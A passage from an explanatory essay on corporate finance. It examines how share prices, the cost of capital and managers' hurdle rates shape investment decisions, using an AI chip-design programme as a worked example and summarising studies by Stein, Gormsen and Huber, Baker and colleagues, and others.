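| Two rounds handed over, and spent even if the project fails | +21 | +12 |

When investors commit money for only one round at a time, they fund the project in an open market and refuse in a shut one. Both decisions are rational, because each investor correctly expects the others to do the same. If investors promise two rounds at the start, the project is worth funding in either market. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove that a large enough promise removes the financing risk from any project exposed to it, provided investors can cancel if the project fails.

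A rich backer who hasn't promised further funding is less help. When the market is shut, an investor with enough money for a second round faces the same poor prospects as everyone else, and so also refuses. The exception is an investor rich enough never to need the market again. If a project needs $5 million a year and money earns 10%, that investor needs $50 million. A company whose existing business brings in $5 million a year in cash is protected in the same way.

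Selling shares commits investors strongly, because they cannot demand their money back. If the firm in the chip example sells $4 billion of shares before it starts, it can pay for all four years even if its share price then collapses. A high share price can therefore help a slow project even if it doesn't lower the return investors expect, because it lets the firm raise the whole sum early with little dilution.

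Bolton, Chen and Wang (2013) reach a similar conclusion for firms in general in *Market Timing, Investment, and Risk Management*. In their model, firms that face changeable funding conditions sell shares in good times even when they don't need the money yet. According to NBER's *Dynamic Corporate Finance under Costly Equity Issuance*, firms that enter a crisis with little cash cut investment and sell assets in a hurry, although their productivity has not changed. Bolton and colleagues also find that raising money early may prevent much of the damage from a crisis, so financing risk is mainly a problem for firms that did not or could not raise it in time.

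### The price of paying in advance

Investors have good reason to pay in stages, because it lets them stop when the news is bad. They can learn whether a new technology works only by making a series of investments, and most new ventures fail completely, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*. Managers who already have all the money may carry on after bad news, since they enjoy running the project and the money is not theirs.

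In the start-up model, giving up the chance to stop costs investors 20% of the second payment of 100, discounted by a year, or about 18 (the difference between the last two rows of the table). That is enough to make them slightly prefer to fund one round at a time when the market is open, but when it is shut they would rather fund two rounds at once than only one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore expect fewer start-ups to get funding in bad times, but expect those that do to get more relative to their spending. They cite anecdotal evidence that this happened in 2009.

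The cost can also be large for a chip programme. Suppose there is a 20% chance that engineers discover after two years that the design will never work. The last two payments have a present value of $1.43 billion at 10%, so the right to cancel them is worth about $0.29 billion, more than twice the programme's net present value without that right.

A contract can preserve some of this value by releasing money as the project reaches agreed milestones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf say such contracts rarely cover more than one future funding round, because investors in a novel project struggle to define success in advance. They contrast a coal power plant, which investors can fund in full upfront, with a new kind of biofuel plant, which needs pilot tests first. A company's first chip is more like the biofuel plant, while an experienced team's third chip is more like the coal plant. But tape-out and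 a working first chip are unusually clear milestones, so investors may find a chip programme easier to fund this way than most research.

### Does a risky chip deserve a high rate anyway?

A firm should discount a chip programme at a rate that reflects the programme's own risk. If its shareholders accept a 6% return because its existing business is safe, it cannot assume they would accept 6% on a much riskier chip. But the fact that chip programmes often fail does not by itself mean a firm should use a high rate whatever its share price, because investors have little reason to demand a higher return for risk they can diversify away.

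Investors can diversify away most of the risk of technical failure. An investor with small stakes in 100 chip programmes, each with an independent 20% chance of failure, can expect about 80 to succeed and will rarely see fewer than 70. The failures still cost money, but they belong in the forecast of cash flows. In the worked example, the average saving of $0.9 billion could reflect an 80% chance of saving $1.125 billion and a 20% chance of saving nothing. A manager who then raises the discount rate from 10% to 13% because the chip might fail counts the same risk twice and rejects a worthwhile programme.

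Diversification does not help with risk tied to the whole economy. If a recession cuts demand for AI, every chip programme saves less, and it does so when investors are already losing money elsewhere. The standard measure of this risk is beta, the average percentage change in a share's price when the market moves by 1%. The capital asset pricing model, which most large companies use, turns it into a required return:

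cost of equity = safe rate + beta × market premium

The market premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe government debt. Hommel and colleagues set it at 5%. Shares can have a high beta even when most of their volatility is unrelated to the market. For US car makers, NYU Stern's *Total Betas by Sector* (2026) gives an average correlation with the market of 18%, which implies that the market explains only about 3% of the variation in a typical car maker's returns. Yet their average beta is 1.46, which adds 7.3 percentage points to the safe rate.

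Share prices fit this theory poorly. Hommel and colleagues calculated the discount rate implied by each firm's share price and earnings forecasts, and found that beta made no reliable difference to it. An extra percentage point of firm-specific volatility, measured from daily returns, was associated with a rate 0.57 percentage points higher, or 0.77 points higher when they replaced analysts' forecasts with less biased statistical ones. The effect shrank to between 0.2 and 0.3 points after they controlled for other differences between firms. Investors may therefore demand a higher return for risk they could diversify away. That would matter more to a start-up with a single chip than to a company worth $1.5 trillion, which would lose about 0.2% of its value if a $3 billion programme proved worthless.

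*Valuation and Return Dynamics of New Ventures* (Berk, Green and Naik, 1998) offers a better argument for a high discount rate early on. It models a project that a firm develops in stages, with purely technical risks that investors can diversify away. Investors in the model still require the highest return at the start and a lower one as the project nears completion, because the project's exposure to the economy also starts high and falls.

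In the chip example, suppose a weak economy cuts all expected savings by 10%. A finished programme loses 10% of its value. A half-finished one loses 18%, because the firm still owes two payments that do not shrink with the savings. A programme that is just starting loses three times its net present value. *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2001) found a similar pattern among start-ups, whose betas fell from near 1 in the first funding round to near zero in the fourth. A new chip programme may therefore warrant a higher discount rate than a purchase of ready-made chips, even if investors demand no extra return for its technical risk.

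A project can become safer as it nears completion, but the technology behind it can become riskier for investors as it spreads. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology that is at first too small to affect most people's wealth, so investors can diversify its risk away. As wide adoption becomes likely, the technology's success or failure starts to affect wealth across the economy, so investors can no longer diversify the risk away and discount rates rise. Pástor and Veronesi argue that higher discount rates can eventually bring share prices down even while the technology is doing well.

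Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, accept that AI's risk is probably already spreading to the whole economy, but doubt that this will cause a crash. They show that the fall in prices depends on assuming that adoption can happen only on one fixed date. When firms can adopt at any time, discount rates rise gradually and share prices keep climbing under realistic settings. On this view, a company that starts a chip programme now may face a slowly rising cost of capital while it is still spending.

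The rise measured so far is small. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in US firms' betas between 2010 and 2018 with growth in the proportion of their staff who had AI skills. Beta rose by an extra 0.05 at firms where that growth was one standard deviation higher, while research spending and capital expenditure had no such effect. With a market premium of 5%, that adds a quarter of a percentage point to the cost of equity. For a chip programme funded entirely by shareholders, it would reduce the net present value from $0.11 billion to about $0.07 billion. The effect on a chip programme today could be larger, because the data end before the generative AI boom and cover firms that hired AI staff, few of which designed chips.

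## What return should a firm with expensive shares demand of new projects?

A chip programme's risk may justify a 10% discount rate even when the firm's overpriced shares are likely to return much less. Managers who know this must choose which rate to use as the hurdle rate. According to Stein, the choice depends on whether they want to maximise today's share price or the firm's long-run value, and on the firm's finances.

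### One investment, two hurdle rates

In Stein's model, shareholders overestimate the firm's single payout, due in a year, while managers forecast it correctly. The firm can now buy more of the same assets, which shareholders overrate just as much. It would fund the purchase with fairly priced debt rather than new shares.

Suppose the purchase costs $100 and the managers expect it to bring in $107. Shareholders overestimate the payout by 5%, so they expect $112.35. They want a 10% return, which is the right return for the risk, so they value the new assets at 112.35 ÷ 1.10 = $102.1. The firm's shares gain $2.1 in total when it buys them. On the managers' forecast, the assets are worth only 107 ÷ 1.10 = $97.3, so shareholders who wait for the payout lose $2.7.

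Managers who want the highest share price today should make the purchase. They would break even on a payout of $104.8, because shareholders would expect $110 and value it at $100. Their hurdle rate is therefore 4.8%, the same return that an unbiased observer expects from the share. Economists call it catering when managers try to raise the share price by choosing investments that current shareholders overrate.

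Managers who want the highest long-run value should reject the purchase. They need a payout of $110, so their hurdle rate is 10%. That rate depends on the risk of the assets, not on the shareholders' mistake.

The two rules give different answers only when investors are mistaken. The table applies both rules to the three earlier firms, which each trade at 100 times next year's dividend, and assumes the new project is like the firm's existing business.

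| Managers' aim | Genuine growth | Low required return | Mistaken growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share price today | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Highest long-run value | 10% | 6% | 10% |

Catering also works only if shareholders overrate the new project itself. Shareholders who are too optimistic about a firm's cars may judge its chip programme realistically. In that case, starting a bad programme lowers the share price immediately, and even managers who care only about today's price should reject it.

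For Stein, the better aim depends partly on when shareholders will sell. Those who must sell soon benefit from a high price now, while those who hold on, perhaps to avoid capital gains tax, benefit from long-run value. Long-term shareholders may still prefer managers to follow the market, because they can't check a manager's private forecast. An executive who wants to build a chip can always claim to expect large savings. A hurdle rate taken from market prices makes it harder to justify the chip that way, though it also brings the market's mistakes into the decision.

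A short horizon can also lead a firm to give up good projects. In the model in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig 2026), everyone is rational, but the gap between market-implied and fundamental returns still causes individual firms to invest too much and to liquidate projects with a positive net present value.

### When the firm's finances change the answer

Stein then asks whether managers who care only about long-run value might still have reason to use the lower rate. He assumes each firm has a best mix of debt and equity. Too much debt can lead to financial distress, and too little can also be costly.

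If small departures from this mix cost the firm nothing, the hurdle rate stays at 10%, because the firm can sell overpriced shares and keep the cash.

If departures are costly, a project has an extra benefit, because it lets the firm sell more overpriced shares without holding too much cash or too little debt. Stein's condition for the best level of investment then gives

hurdle rate = D × k + (1 − D) × (c + i)

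Here D is the fraction of the project that the firm can fund with debt while keeping its best mix of debt and equity, k is the return that the assets' risk justifies, and c is the expected return on the shares. Selling shares pushes their price down, and i is the resulting loss on the last dollar of shares sold. With k at 10% and c at 4.8%, the formula gives these hurdle rates.

| Fraction that debt can fund | No loss from selling shares | Loss of 3 cents on the last dollar | Loss of 8 cents on the last dollar |
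|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 7.4% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| None | 4.8% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

A firm that can't borrow against a project but can sell shares without moving the price should use the same 4.8% hurdle rate as managers who care only about today's price. But the advantage disappears when selling shares pushes the price down sharply. In the last column, the firm sells shares only because it needs the money, and its hurdle rate rises above 10% even though the shares are overvalued.

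Lenders can usually take over a data centre if the borrower defaults, but they can't recover chip designers' salaries. Under the formula, an overvalued firm therefore has more reason to lower its hurdle rate for chip design than for a data centre. Stein expects a cash-strapped software developer's investment to respond more to its share price than that of a utility with a top credit rating and plenty of physical assets. A large, profitable technology company has software that is hard to borrow against, but its finances are closer to the utility's. If it can hold extra cash at little cost, overvaluation gives it little reason to accept a lower return on chips.

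By contrast, an undervalued firm's hurdle rate rises when departing from its best mix of debt and equity is costly, because money it invests can't be used to buy back its own cheap shares.

### Why the usual formula can give Tesla a high rate

Stein's long-run rule requires an estimate of how risky the assets are. Firms can get this estimate from the capital asset pricing model (the safe rate plus beta times the market premium). According to a survey by John Graham that Hommel and colleagues cite, 85% of large corporations used the model in 2021. Many firms combine it with other methods.

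The model can still be useful for this purpose despite its poor record at predicting share returns, because beta may measure the risk of the underlying business even if investors misprice shares. Stein cites a 1975 study by William Beaver and James Manegold, who compared betas calculated from accounting profits with betas from share returns. For portfolios of ten shares, the correlation was about 0.70 to 0.90. An individual share's beta can be less reliable. If enthusiasm for the share rises and falls with enthusiasm for the market, but by more, beta can make the business look riskier than it is.

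This matters for a volatile, highly valued share such as Tesla's. If safe government debt pays 4% and the market premium is 5%, a car maker with the industry's average beta of 1.46 has a cost of equity of

4% + 1.46 × 5% = 11.3%

The average share, with a beta of 1, would have a cost of equity of 9%. If Tesla's beta were 2, its cost of equity would be 14%. A manager who follows the formula would then demand a higher return from a chip programme at Tesla than at an average company, however highly investors valued Tesla's shares.

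Valuation doesn't appear in the formula. If a share price doubles and beta stays the same, the calculated cost of equity doesn't change, but the calculated cost of capital can rise. In the earlier example, 80% equity at 10% and 20% debt at 5% gave a cost of capital of 9%. If that firm's share price doubles, equity makes up 89% of its funding, and the calculated cost of capital rises to 9.4%. A careful analyst would also lower beta, because shares are less risky when the firm has less debt relative to its value. But analysts usually estimate beta from past returns, so the estimate can take years to reflect the change.

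### What managers tell investors

Surveys show which formula firms use, but not how the result affects their hurdle rates. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, had a team read 74,000 paragraphs from investor calls between 2002 and 2021 and record only figures that managers stated explicitly. The team found 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 firms and 2,673 estimates of the cost of capital from 1,303 firms. Most of the firms were large. In early 2014, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

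The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, and the average cost of capital was 8.4%. This gap of about seven percentage points is misleading because many firms leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Gormsen and Huber could confirm that the forecasts included all these costs for only 15% of the hurdle rates. Those rates averaged 11.5%, so the real gap is probably closer to three points.

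Hurdle rates seem to affect investment. When a firm's hurdle rate rose by one percentage point, its net investment over the following year was lower by 0.8% of its physical capital. The estimate barely changed when Gormsen and Huber controlled for the firm's valuation and cost of capital.

Managers revise their estimates of the cost of capital far more often than their hurdle rates. Between observations up to two years apart, about 70% of firms changed their estimate of the cost of capital, but only 17% changed their hurdle rate. A one-point change in the cost of capital had no measurable effect on the hurdle rate within two years. After three or four years, the hurdle rate had moved by about 0.25 points, and after twelve or more by about 0.6, though the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full one-point adjustment. A chip programme that takes four or five years to reach volume production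 could be finished before a lower cost of capital had much effect on the firm's hurdle rate.

Many managers defend stable hurdle rates as a way to stop executives from expanding the firm for its own sake. Managers can keep hurdle rates stable more easily at firms with market power, where competition doesn't force returns down towards the cost of capital. As the cost of capital fell, these firms let the gap between it and their hurdle rates widen, while firms with little market power did not widen it much. The average gap at US firms rose from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, according to Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025).

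### Do managers of expensive firms see their capital as cheap?

Managers of highly valued firms report almost the same cost of capital as other managers. Gormsen and Huber (2024), in *Firms’ Perceived Cost of Capital*, sorted firms into five groups by the book value of their equity relative to market value. The average reported cost of capital was only about 0.2 percentage points lower in the group with the most expensive shares than in the group with the cheapest. When they sorted firms by beta instead, the average rose from around 8% in the lowest group to just under 9.5% in the highest.

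That 0.2-point difference is small compared with the gap in returns. Among large firms, expensive shares returned about 1.5 percentage points a year less than cheap ones over ten years, though the estimate is imprecise. Most managers of expensive firms therefore don't seem to account for the lower returns their shareholders are likely to earn.

A firm's size matters more. The smallest listed firms reported a cost of capital slightly above 11%, and the largest slightly above 8%. Size is measured by market value, so a rising share price could lower the reported figure by making the firm larger. But large and small firms differ in many other ways, and a company worth a trillion dollars is already in the top group.

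In a newer version of their study, Gormsen and Huber test what are in effect Stein's two rules. If managers wanted to maximise today's market value, they would set the cost of capital equal to the return an unbiased observer expects on the firm's shares and debt. Gormsen and Huber strongly reject the hypothesis that managers do this. A benchmark based on fundamental risk does better, explaining about half of the variation in the cost of capital between firms. This is closer to Stein's long-run rule, though managers may follow it simply because they learned a formula that leaves out the share price.

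They also found that managers seem to adopt investors' mistaken expectations about returns. At the firm whose growth investors overestimate, a manager who shares their optimism puts the cost of equity at 10% instead of 6%, so overvaluation doesn't lower the hurdle rate even though the firm can raise money cheaply.

### One rate for cars, advertising and chips

Textbooks recommend a separate discount rate for each kind of project, but most firms use the same rate for all of them. Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) studied the effects of this habit in *The WACC Fallacy* (WACC is the weighted average cost of capital). In their example, a project that pays $1 a year for ever is worth $10 at the correct rate of 10%, but a manager who uses 8% values it at $12.50, which is 25% too high.

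The study covered US firms that operated in more than one industry between 1987 and 2007, about 750 a year, and estimated each division's risk from its industry's beta. If a firm judges every division by the rate that suits its main business, it will invest too much in riskier divisions and too little in safer ones. As predicted, smaller divisions invested more when their beta was high relative to that of the main business, after allowing for their growth opportunities. The pattern was weaker in larger divisions, where mistakes would cost more, and at firms whose chief executive owned a sizeable stake and so had more to lose. It also faded over time.

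Krüger and colleagues found a similar problem in acquisitions. When the buyer had a lower beta than the business it bought, the buyer's announcement return was lower by 0.8% of its market value, or about 8% of the deal price ($16 million on average).

A chip unit inside a larger company could face the same problem, though Krüger and colleagues didn't study chip units. The earlier programme costs $4 billion over four years and then saves $0.9 billion a year for eight. A car maker that applies its 11.3% cost of equity to every project would calculate a net present value of −$0.10 billion and reject it. An advertising firm with a beta of 1.1, and therefore a 9.5% rate, would calculate +$0.20 billion and approve it. Neither decision depends on how highly investors value the firm. The car maker has rejected a worthwhile project if the chip's own risk justifies a 10% rate, and the advertising firm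 has approved a bad one if that risk justifies 12%.

### How far does a higher share price reach?

A rough calculation from Gormsen and Huber's estimates suggests that even a large rise in share prices lowers hurdle rates only slightly. If prices across the market rise by a third and earnings stay the same, earnings fall from, say, 4% of the price to 3%. In US data, when this ratio falls by one point, managers' estimates of their cost of capital are about half a point lower. After three or four years, firms have lowered their hurdle rates by a quarter of that, or about 0.13 points. At a discount rate of around 10%, this reduction raises the chip programme's net present value by only about $0.02 billion.

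A rise in a firm's own share price probably has a similarly small effect. Even if the firm cut its hurdle rate by the full 0.2-point difference between firms with the cheapest and most expensive shares, the programme's value would rise by only about $0.03 billion, roughly a tenth of what a one-year delay would cost.

Gormsen and Huber also show how the gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital weakens the link between valuation and investment. They start from Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by the replacement cost of its assets. In the standard theory, a firm expands when Q is above one, because the market values new assets at more than they cost. But managers who use a higher rate than the market place a lower value on the same assets, so Gormsen and Huber adjust the ratio:

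adjusted Q = Q ÷ (1 + gap × duration)

Duration is the average number of years until the firm's cash arrives, weighted by present value. They estimate it at 20 years for listed firms. With a gap of five percentage points, the divisor is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. A firm that the market values at twice the cost of its assets then has an adjusted Q of one, so its managers see no reason to expand.

The adjustment is larger for firms whose cash arrives later. Gormsen and Huber use the price-to-earnings ratio as a rough measure of duration for shares. On that basis, managers of a debt-free firm trading at 100 times earnings would want to expand only if its Q reached six. The formula assumes steady growth, so it is least reliable for young, fast-growing firms. But if managers keep their hurdle rates well above the cost of capital, they may not approve a chip programme that is slow to pay off, even when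 the firm's share price is very high.

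## When does an expensive share price raise investment?

A high share price barely changes managers' hurdle rates, but it could still increase investment by making it easier to raise money. Economists have argued about this at least since 1936, when John Maynard Keynes wrote that share prices are partly irrational. On this view, a firm may sell overvalued shares and invest the money.

Economists usually read Tobin's Q theory to mean that share prices only reflect how profitable investment will be. If a firm's next factory looks more profitable, its share price and its investment both rise, but the higher price need not cause the investment. Blanchard, Rhee and Summers (1990) point out in *The Stock Market, Profit and Investment* that James Tobin himself, like Keynes, began with the sale of new shares. But economists have mostly used Q as a measure of profitability.

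Investment and share prices tend to rise together, which fits both views. To tell the views apart, researchers need to know which firms would respond to a mistaken price.

### A firm that has to sell undervalued shares

*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) answers this question with a simplified version of Stein's model. A firm invests K today and receives f(K) in a year. Each extra dollar invested brings in less than the one before. The managers know what the shares are really worth and act for the existing shareholders. They can borrow a fraction D of the cost of new assets at a fair rate, but must pay for the rest with the firm's own cash or by selling shares.

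The existing shareholders' gain is

f(K) ÷ (1 + r) − K + δ × e

Here r is the discount rate that the project's risk justifies, e is the amount of shares sold and δ is the mispricing. Existing shareholders gain 20 cents on each dollar of shares sold when δ is 20% and lose 20 cents when it is −20%.

A firm with no cash must sell (1 − D) × K of shares to invest K. If its shares are undervalued, it will sell no more than that. It invests until one more dollar adds nothing to the gain, which happens when

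f′(K) ÷ (1 + r) = 1 − δ × (1 − D)

The left side is the present value of what the last dollar invested brings in, where f′(K) is the extra output. The right side is that dollar plus any loss on the shares sold to fund it.

Suppose that investing K million dollars produces output worth 22√K million dollars a year later, and that the discount rate, r, is 10%. The last dollar invested then adds output with a present value of 10 ÷ √K dollars. If the shares are fairly priced, the firm stops investing when this equals $1, at $100 million. Now suppose the shares are worth 20% more than their price and the firm can borrow half the cost of the investment. For each dollar it invests, it sells 50 cents of shares, which costs existing shareholders another 10 cents. It therefore stops when 10 ÷ √K equals 1.10, at $83 million. If it can't borrow, the extra cost is 20 cents per dollar, and it stops at $69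 million.

The table gives the investment, in millions of dollars, at other share prices.

| Share price | No cash, can borrow half | No cash, can't borrow | Plenty of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% undervalued | 69 | 51 | 100 |
| 20% undervalued | 83 | 69 | 100 |
| 10% undervalued | 91 | 83 | 100 |
| Fair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% overvalued | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Existing shareholders are better off here if the firm gives up some good projects. If the firm that can't borrow invested $100 million, its projects would be worth $100 million more than they cost, but existing shareholders would lose $20 million on the share sale and keep $80 million. If it invests only $69 million, its projects are worth $97 million more than they cost, and existing shareholders lose $14 million on the share sale and keep $83 million.

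Baker and colleagues call a firm equity-dependent if it would have to sell shares to reach its best level of investment. If that level is $100 million and the firm can borrow half the cost, it needs $50 million of its own to avoid selling shares. With $60 million, it invests the full $100 million at any share price. With $45 million and shares that are 20% undervalued, it sells no shares and invests $90 million, because the last $10 million of projects wouldn't make up for the loss from selling undervalued shares.

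An overvalued firm sells all the shares it can, but still invests only $100 million if any further project would be worth less than it costs. If it sells $150 million of shares that are worth 20% less than their price, existing shareholders gain $30 million. The firm does better to keep the remaining $50 million in Treasury bills than to spend it on more projects.

In this model, a higher share price raises investment only at equity-dependent firms, and only until the shares are fairly priced. All the extra investment goes to projects with a positive net present value. A higher share price could therefore allow such a chip programme to go ahead despite years of losses, but no price would be high enough if the programme's net present value were negative.

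### How overvaluation can pay for an unsound project

That result depends on the firm being free to hold idle cash. Baker and colleagues contrast it with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's model of mergers, in which an overvalued firm can't just sell shares and buy Treasury bills. It needs a concrete reason for the sale, such as buying another company.

Suppose the firm that can't borrow has to put all the money from its share sale into projects. With shares 20% overvalued, each dollar invested brings existing shareholders a gain of 20 cents on the shares sold. The firm now stops when 10 ÷ √K equals 0.80, so it invests $156 million. Its projects create $94 million of value instead of $100 million, but existing shareholders also gain $31 million from the share sale, for a total of $125 million. If the firm had sold only $100 million of shares and invested the money, they would have gained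 $120 million. The last $56 million of investment destroys value, and the buyers of the new shares bear the loss.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that investors might object to idle cash because they may be optimistic about the firm's line of business rather than the firm itself. If so, the firm could end the bubble by selling shares to invest elsewhere. This seems plausible for an AI company. Investors who are excited about AI would probably be more willing to accept a share sale that funds a chip programme than one that funds a large holding of government debt.

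Catering can lead to overspending without any share sale. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, model a firm whose shareholders will each have to sell at some unknown date. Investors overvalue all the firm's assets by a fraction α, including any it adds, and the overvaluation fades at a yearly rate p. Shareholders sell at a yearly rate q. Managers who want the best result for the average shareholder invest until

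V′(K) = c ÷ γ, where γ = 1 + α × q ÷ (q + p)

Here V′(K) is the true value added by the last unit of capital, c is the cost of that unit, and γ accounts for the overvaluation that shareholders can expect to remain when they sell.

In the earlier example, c is 1 and V′(K) is 10 ÷ √K. Suppose the assets are 20% overvalued and p is 0.2, so nearly a fifth of the overvaluation disappears each year. If shareholders keep their shares for one year on average, γ is 1.17 and the firm invests $136 million. If they keep them for twenty years, γ is 1.04 and it invests $108 million. The firm overspends most when shareholders trade often and the overvaluation disappears slowly.

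In Baker and colleagues' model, the share price doesn't affect investment at a firm with plenty of cash, but catering can. Catering is therefore the more relevant risk at a large, profitable company, provided that investors overrate the new project too.

A firm may also expand so that it has more overvalued business to sell. *Do stock price bubbles influence corporate investment?* (Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman, 2005) assumes that investors disagree about a firm's value. Pessimists could bet against the shares by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If this is difficult or expensive, the price mostly reflects the optimists' opinions and can be too high even when the average opinion is right.

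The firm can take advantage by selling new shares to the optimists. But to sell more, it has to attract less optimistic buyers, which lowers the price. Like a monopolist, it limits its sales to keep the price up, so it stops selling while the shares are still overvalued.

Suppose the share price is 1.5 times the true value before the firm sells any shares, and falls by 0.02 times the true value for each 1% of the firm sold. If n is the fraction sold, the price is 1.5 − 2n times the true value. The last share sold adds only 1.5 − 4n times the true value to the proceeds, because selling it lowers the price of all the others. The firm stops selling when the last share adds exactly its true value, which happens when it has sold 12.5% of itself at 1.25 times the true value. If the price falls five times as fast, the firm sells only 2.5%, at the same price.

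The shares are 25% overvalued in both cases, but existing shareholders gain 3.1% of the firm's true value in the first and only 0.6% in the second. In the model, investors agree about the value of cash and disagree only about the operating business, so overvaluation makes extra investment worthwhile only to the extent of this gain. With the earlier output formula, the firm would invest $106 million in the first case and $101 million in the second, instead of $100 million. Gilchrist and colleagues conclude that a large bubble need not distort investment much. They think this describes Amazon and Yahoo in the late 1990s, which sold surprisingly little of their equity despite very high valuations.

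### Do prices matter once profits are known?

Early researchers tested whether share prices still predicted investment after allowing for the performance of the business. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) sets out four explanations for the link. Prices may only give outsiders information that managers already have. Managers may learn from prices, including mistaken ones. Prices may change the cost of raising money. Or managers may follow the market because a low share price could get them fired or lead to a takeover. Investors' mistakes can affect investment in every case except the first.

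Morck and colleagues studied US firms from 1960 to 1987, using 7,950 three-year observations. Growth in sales and cash flow explained 20.8% of the variation in investment growth. Adding each share's return, adjusted for its market risk, raised this to 24.6%. They treat the extra 3.8 percentage points as roughly the most that investors' mistakes could explain, since prices may also contain real news that sales and cash flow miss. But they note that the method could miss mistakes in which investors overreact to real news about the business.

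For a single firm, an extra return of 30% over three years went with about 10% more growth in investment, which is not negligible. But investment varies so much from firm to firm that returns explain little of the variation.

High share prices also did little to encourage firms to issue shares. The estimated chance of a sizeable share issue over three years was 17% for a typical firm and 21% for a firm whose shares had beaten their expected return by 116%. Debt issues explained more of the variation in investment than share issues did.

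Share returns added only 2.2 percentage points to the explained variation in investment among small firms, even though small firms should depend more on selling shares. Baker and colleagues later argued that size is too crude a measure of whether a firm needs to sell shares.

Blanchard and colleagues studied the whole US economy from 1900 to 1988. They split Q into two parts, the value that future profits justify and the ratio of the market price to that value. They used dividends to estimate the first part, because managers tend to set dividends according to the profits they expect to last. Investment rose by about 5.9% when dividends rose by 10% relative to capital, and by about 3% when market value rose by 10% relative to dividends.

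The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the 3% may overstate the effect of mistaken prices. Share prices reflect some news about future profits that dividends do not. If such news accounts for half the variation in the price-to-dividend ratio, an effect of about 3% (half of 5.9%) would appear even if investors' mistakes had no effect. Blanchard and colleagues believed that managers mostly ignore mistaken prices, but admitted that the data would not persuade someone who started with a different view.

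They also examined two periods when many people suspected a bubble. In 1986 and 1987, annual investment growth was 8 to 15 percentage points lower than share prices predicted, and investment did not collapse after the crash of October 1987. US companies were buying back more shares than they issued, which would be surprising if they were using a bubble to pay for investment.

By contrast, net share issues rose from 28% of capital expenditure in 1927 to 74% in 1929, according to figures that include financial companies, but investment grew no faster than predicted from share prices. This roughly matches Baker and colleagues' model, in which overvalued firms sell many shares without investing unusually large amounts. In the early 1930s, investment fell even further than predicted from share prices, which fits neither view well.

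Barro (1989), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, found that changes in share prices predicted total US business investment much better than Q did, even after he allowed for profits. But he also found that US share prices predicted Canadian investment better than Canadian share prices did. Cheap equity does not easily explain this result, because a Canadian firm that sells shares gets its own price, not the US average. US prices may contain better information about demand in both countries. Barro considered several explanations and found none very convincing.

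### Which firms respond most to their share price?

Tests of the whole market may hide a strong effect at the few firms that need to sell shares. Baker and colleagues looked for such an effect among US firms from 1980 to 1999, excluding financial firms and very small ones. Their data had 52,101 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

They ranked the firms using an index based on Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales's study of 49 manufacturers. A firm ranks as more equity-dependent if it has high debt and low cash, cash flow and dividends. They divided the firms into five equal groups and measured how closely each group's capital expenditure followed Q, after allowing for cash flow, lasting differences between firms and conditions in each year.

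Investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices at the most equity-dependent firms as at the least dependent. The coefficients on Q, a firm's market value relative to its assets, were 0.033 and 0.012. Capital expenditure is also measured relative to assets, so an extra dollar of market value was associated with 3.3 cents more capital expenditure a year at the most dependent firms and 1.2 cents more at the least dependent.

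For a firm with $10 billion of assets, a $10 billion rise in market value would be associated with about $330 million more capital expenditure a year in the most dependent group and $120 million more in the least dependent. The larger amount is about two-thirds of the $500 million that an advanced chip costs to design, though the capital expenditure estimates are averages for all kinds of capital spending.

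The most dependent firms also raised more money when their share prices rose. An extra dollar of market value was associated with 6.4 cents more raised from selling shares, compared with 2.1 cents in the least dependent group. With debt included, the figures were 13.6 and 3.6 cents. This fits the model, in which a firm short of money raises debt and equity together.

Q rises with good prospects as well as with overvaluation, so Baker and colleagues repeated the test using each share's return over the following three years, which should be low if the share was overvalued. Firms in every group invested more before low returns. A return 50 percentage points lower went with extra investment of about 0.35% of assets in the most dependent group and 0.2% in the least dependent. These effects are small beside average capital expenditure of about 8% of assets, but the estimates are probably too small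 because later returns depend heavily on luck.

The model also predicts that dependence matters more when shares are undervalued. Among firms whose shares later rose, the most dependent group was about 190% more sensitive to Q than the least dependent. Among those whose shares later fell, it was about 90% more sensitive. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

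*Do stock prices influence corporate decisions?* (Campello and Graham, 2013) studied manufacturers outside the technology sector during the technology bubble of the late 1990s. It found that investment responded strongly to high share prices at firms that had trouble raising money, and concluded that high prices had eased this difficulty. This supports the idea that an expensive share price matters most to firms short of money.

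### Do firms cater to overvalued markets?

Most firms rarely sell shares to pay for investment. Polk and Sapienza cite an estimate that the external equity market provides less than 2% of corporate financing on average. If share prices affect investment only through share sales, they probably have a limited effect on the economy. Catering, in which managers choose investments that investors overvalue in order to raise the share price, could affect many more firms because it doesn't require selling shares.

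To test whether overvaluation raises investment, Polk and Sapienza needed a sign of overvaluation other than the share price. They used discretionary accruals, an estimate of how far a firm's reported profit exceeds its cash flow because of managers' accounting choices. For example, a manager can raise reported profit by recording credit sales early or setting aside too little for bad debts. Earlier researchers had found that shares in firms with high discretionary accruals tend to do badly later, which suggests that investors trust the reported profits too much.

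The main test used 31,659 yearly observations of US firms from 1963 to 2000. Among firms with the same Q and cash flow, those with higher discretionary accruals invested more. A one-standard-deviation increase in these accruals went with extra investment equal to about 2% of the firm's capital, or 7% of average investment. In the earlier example, that would raise investment from $100 million to about $107 million.

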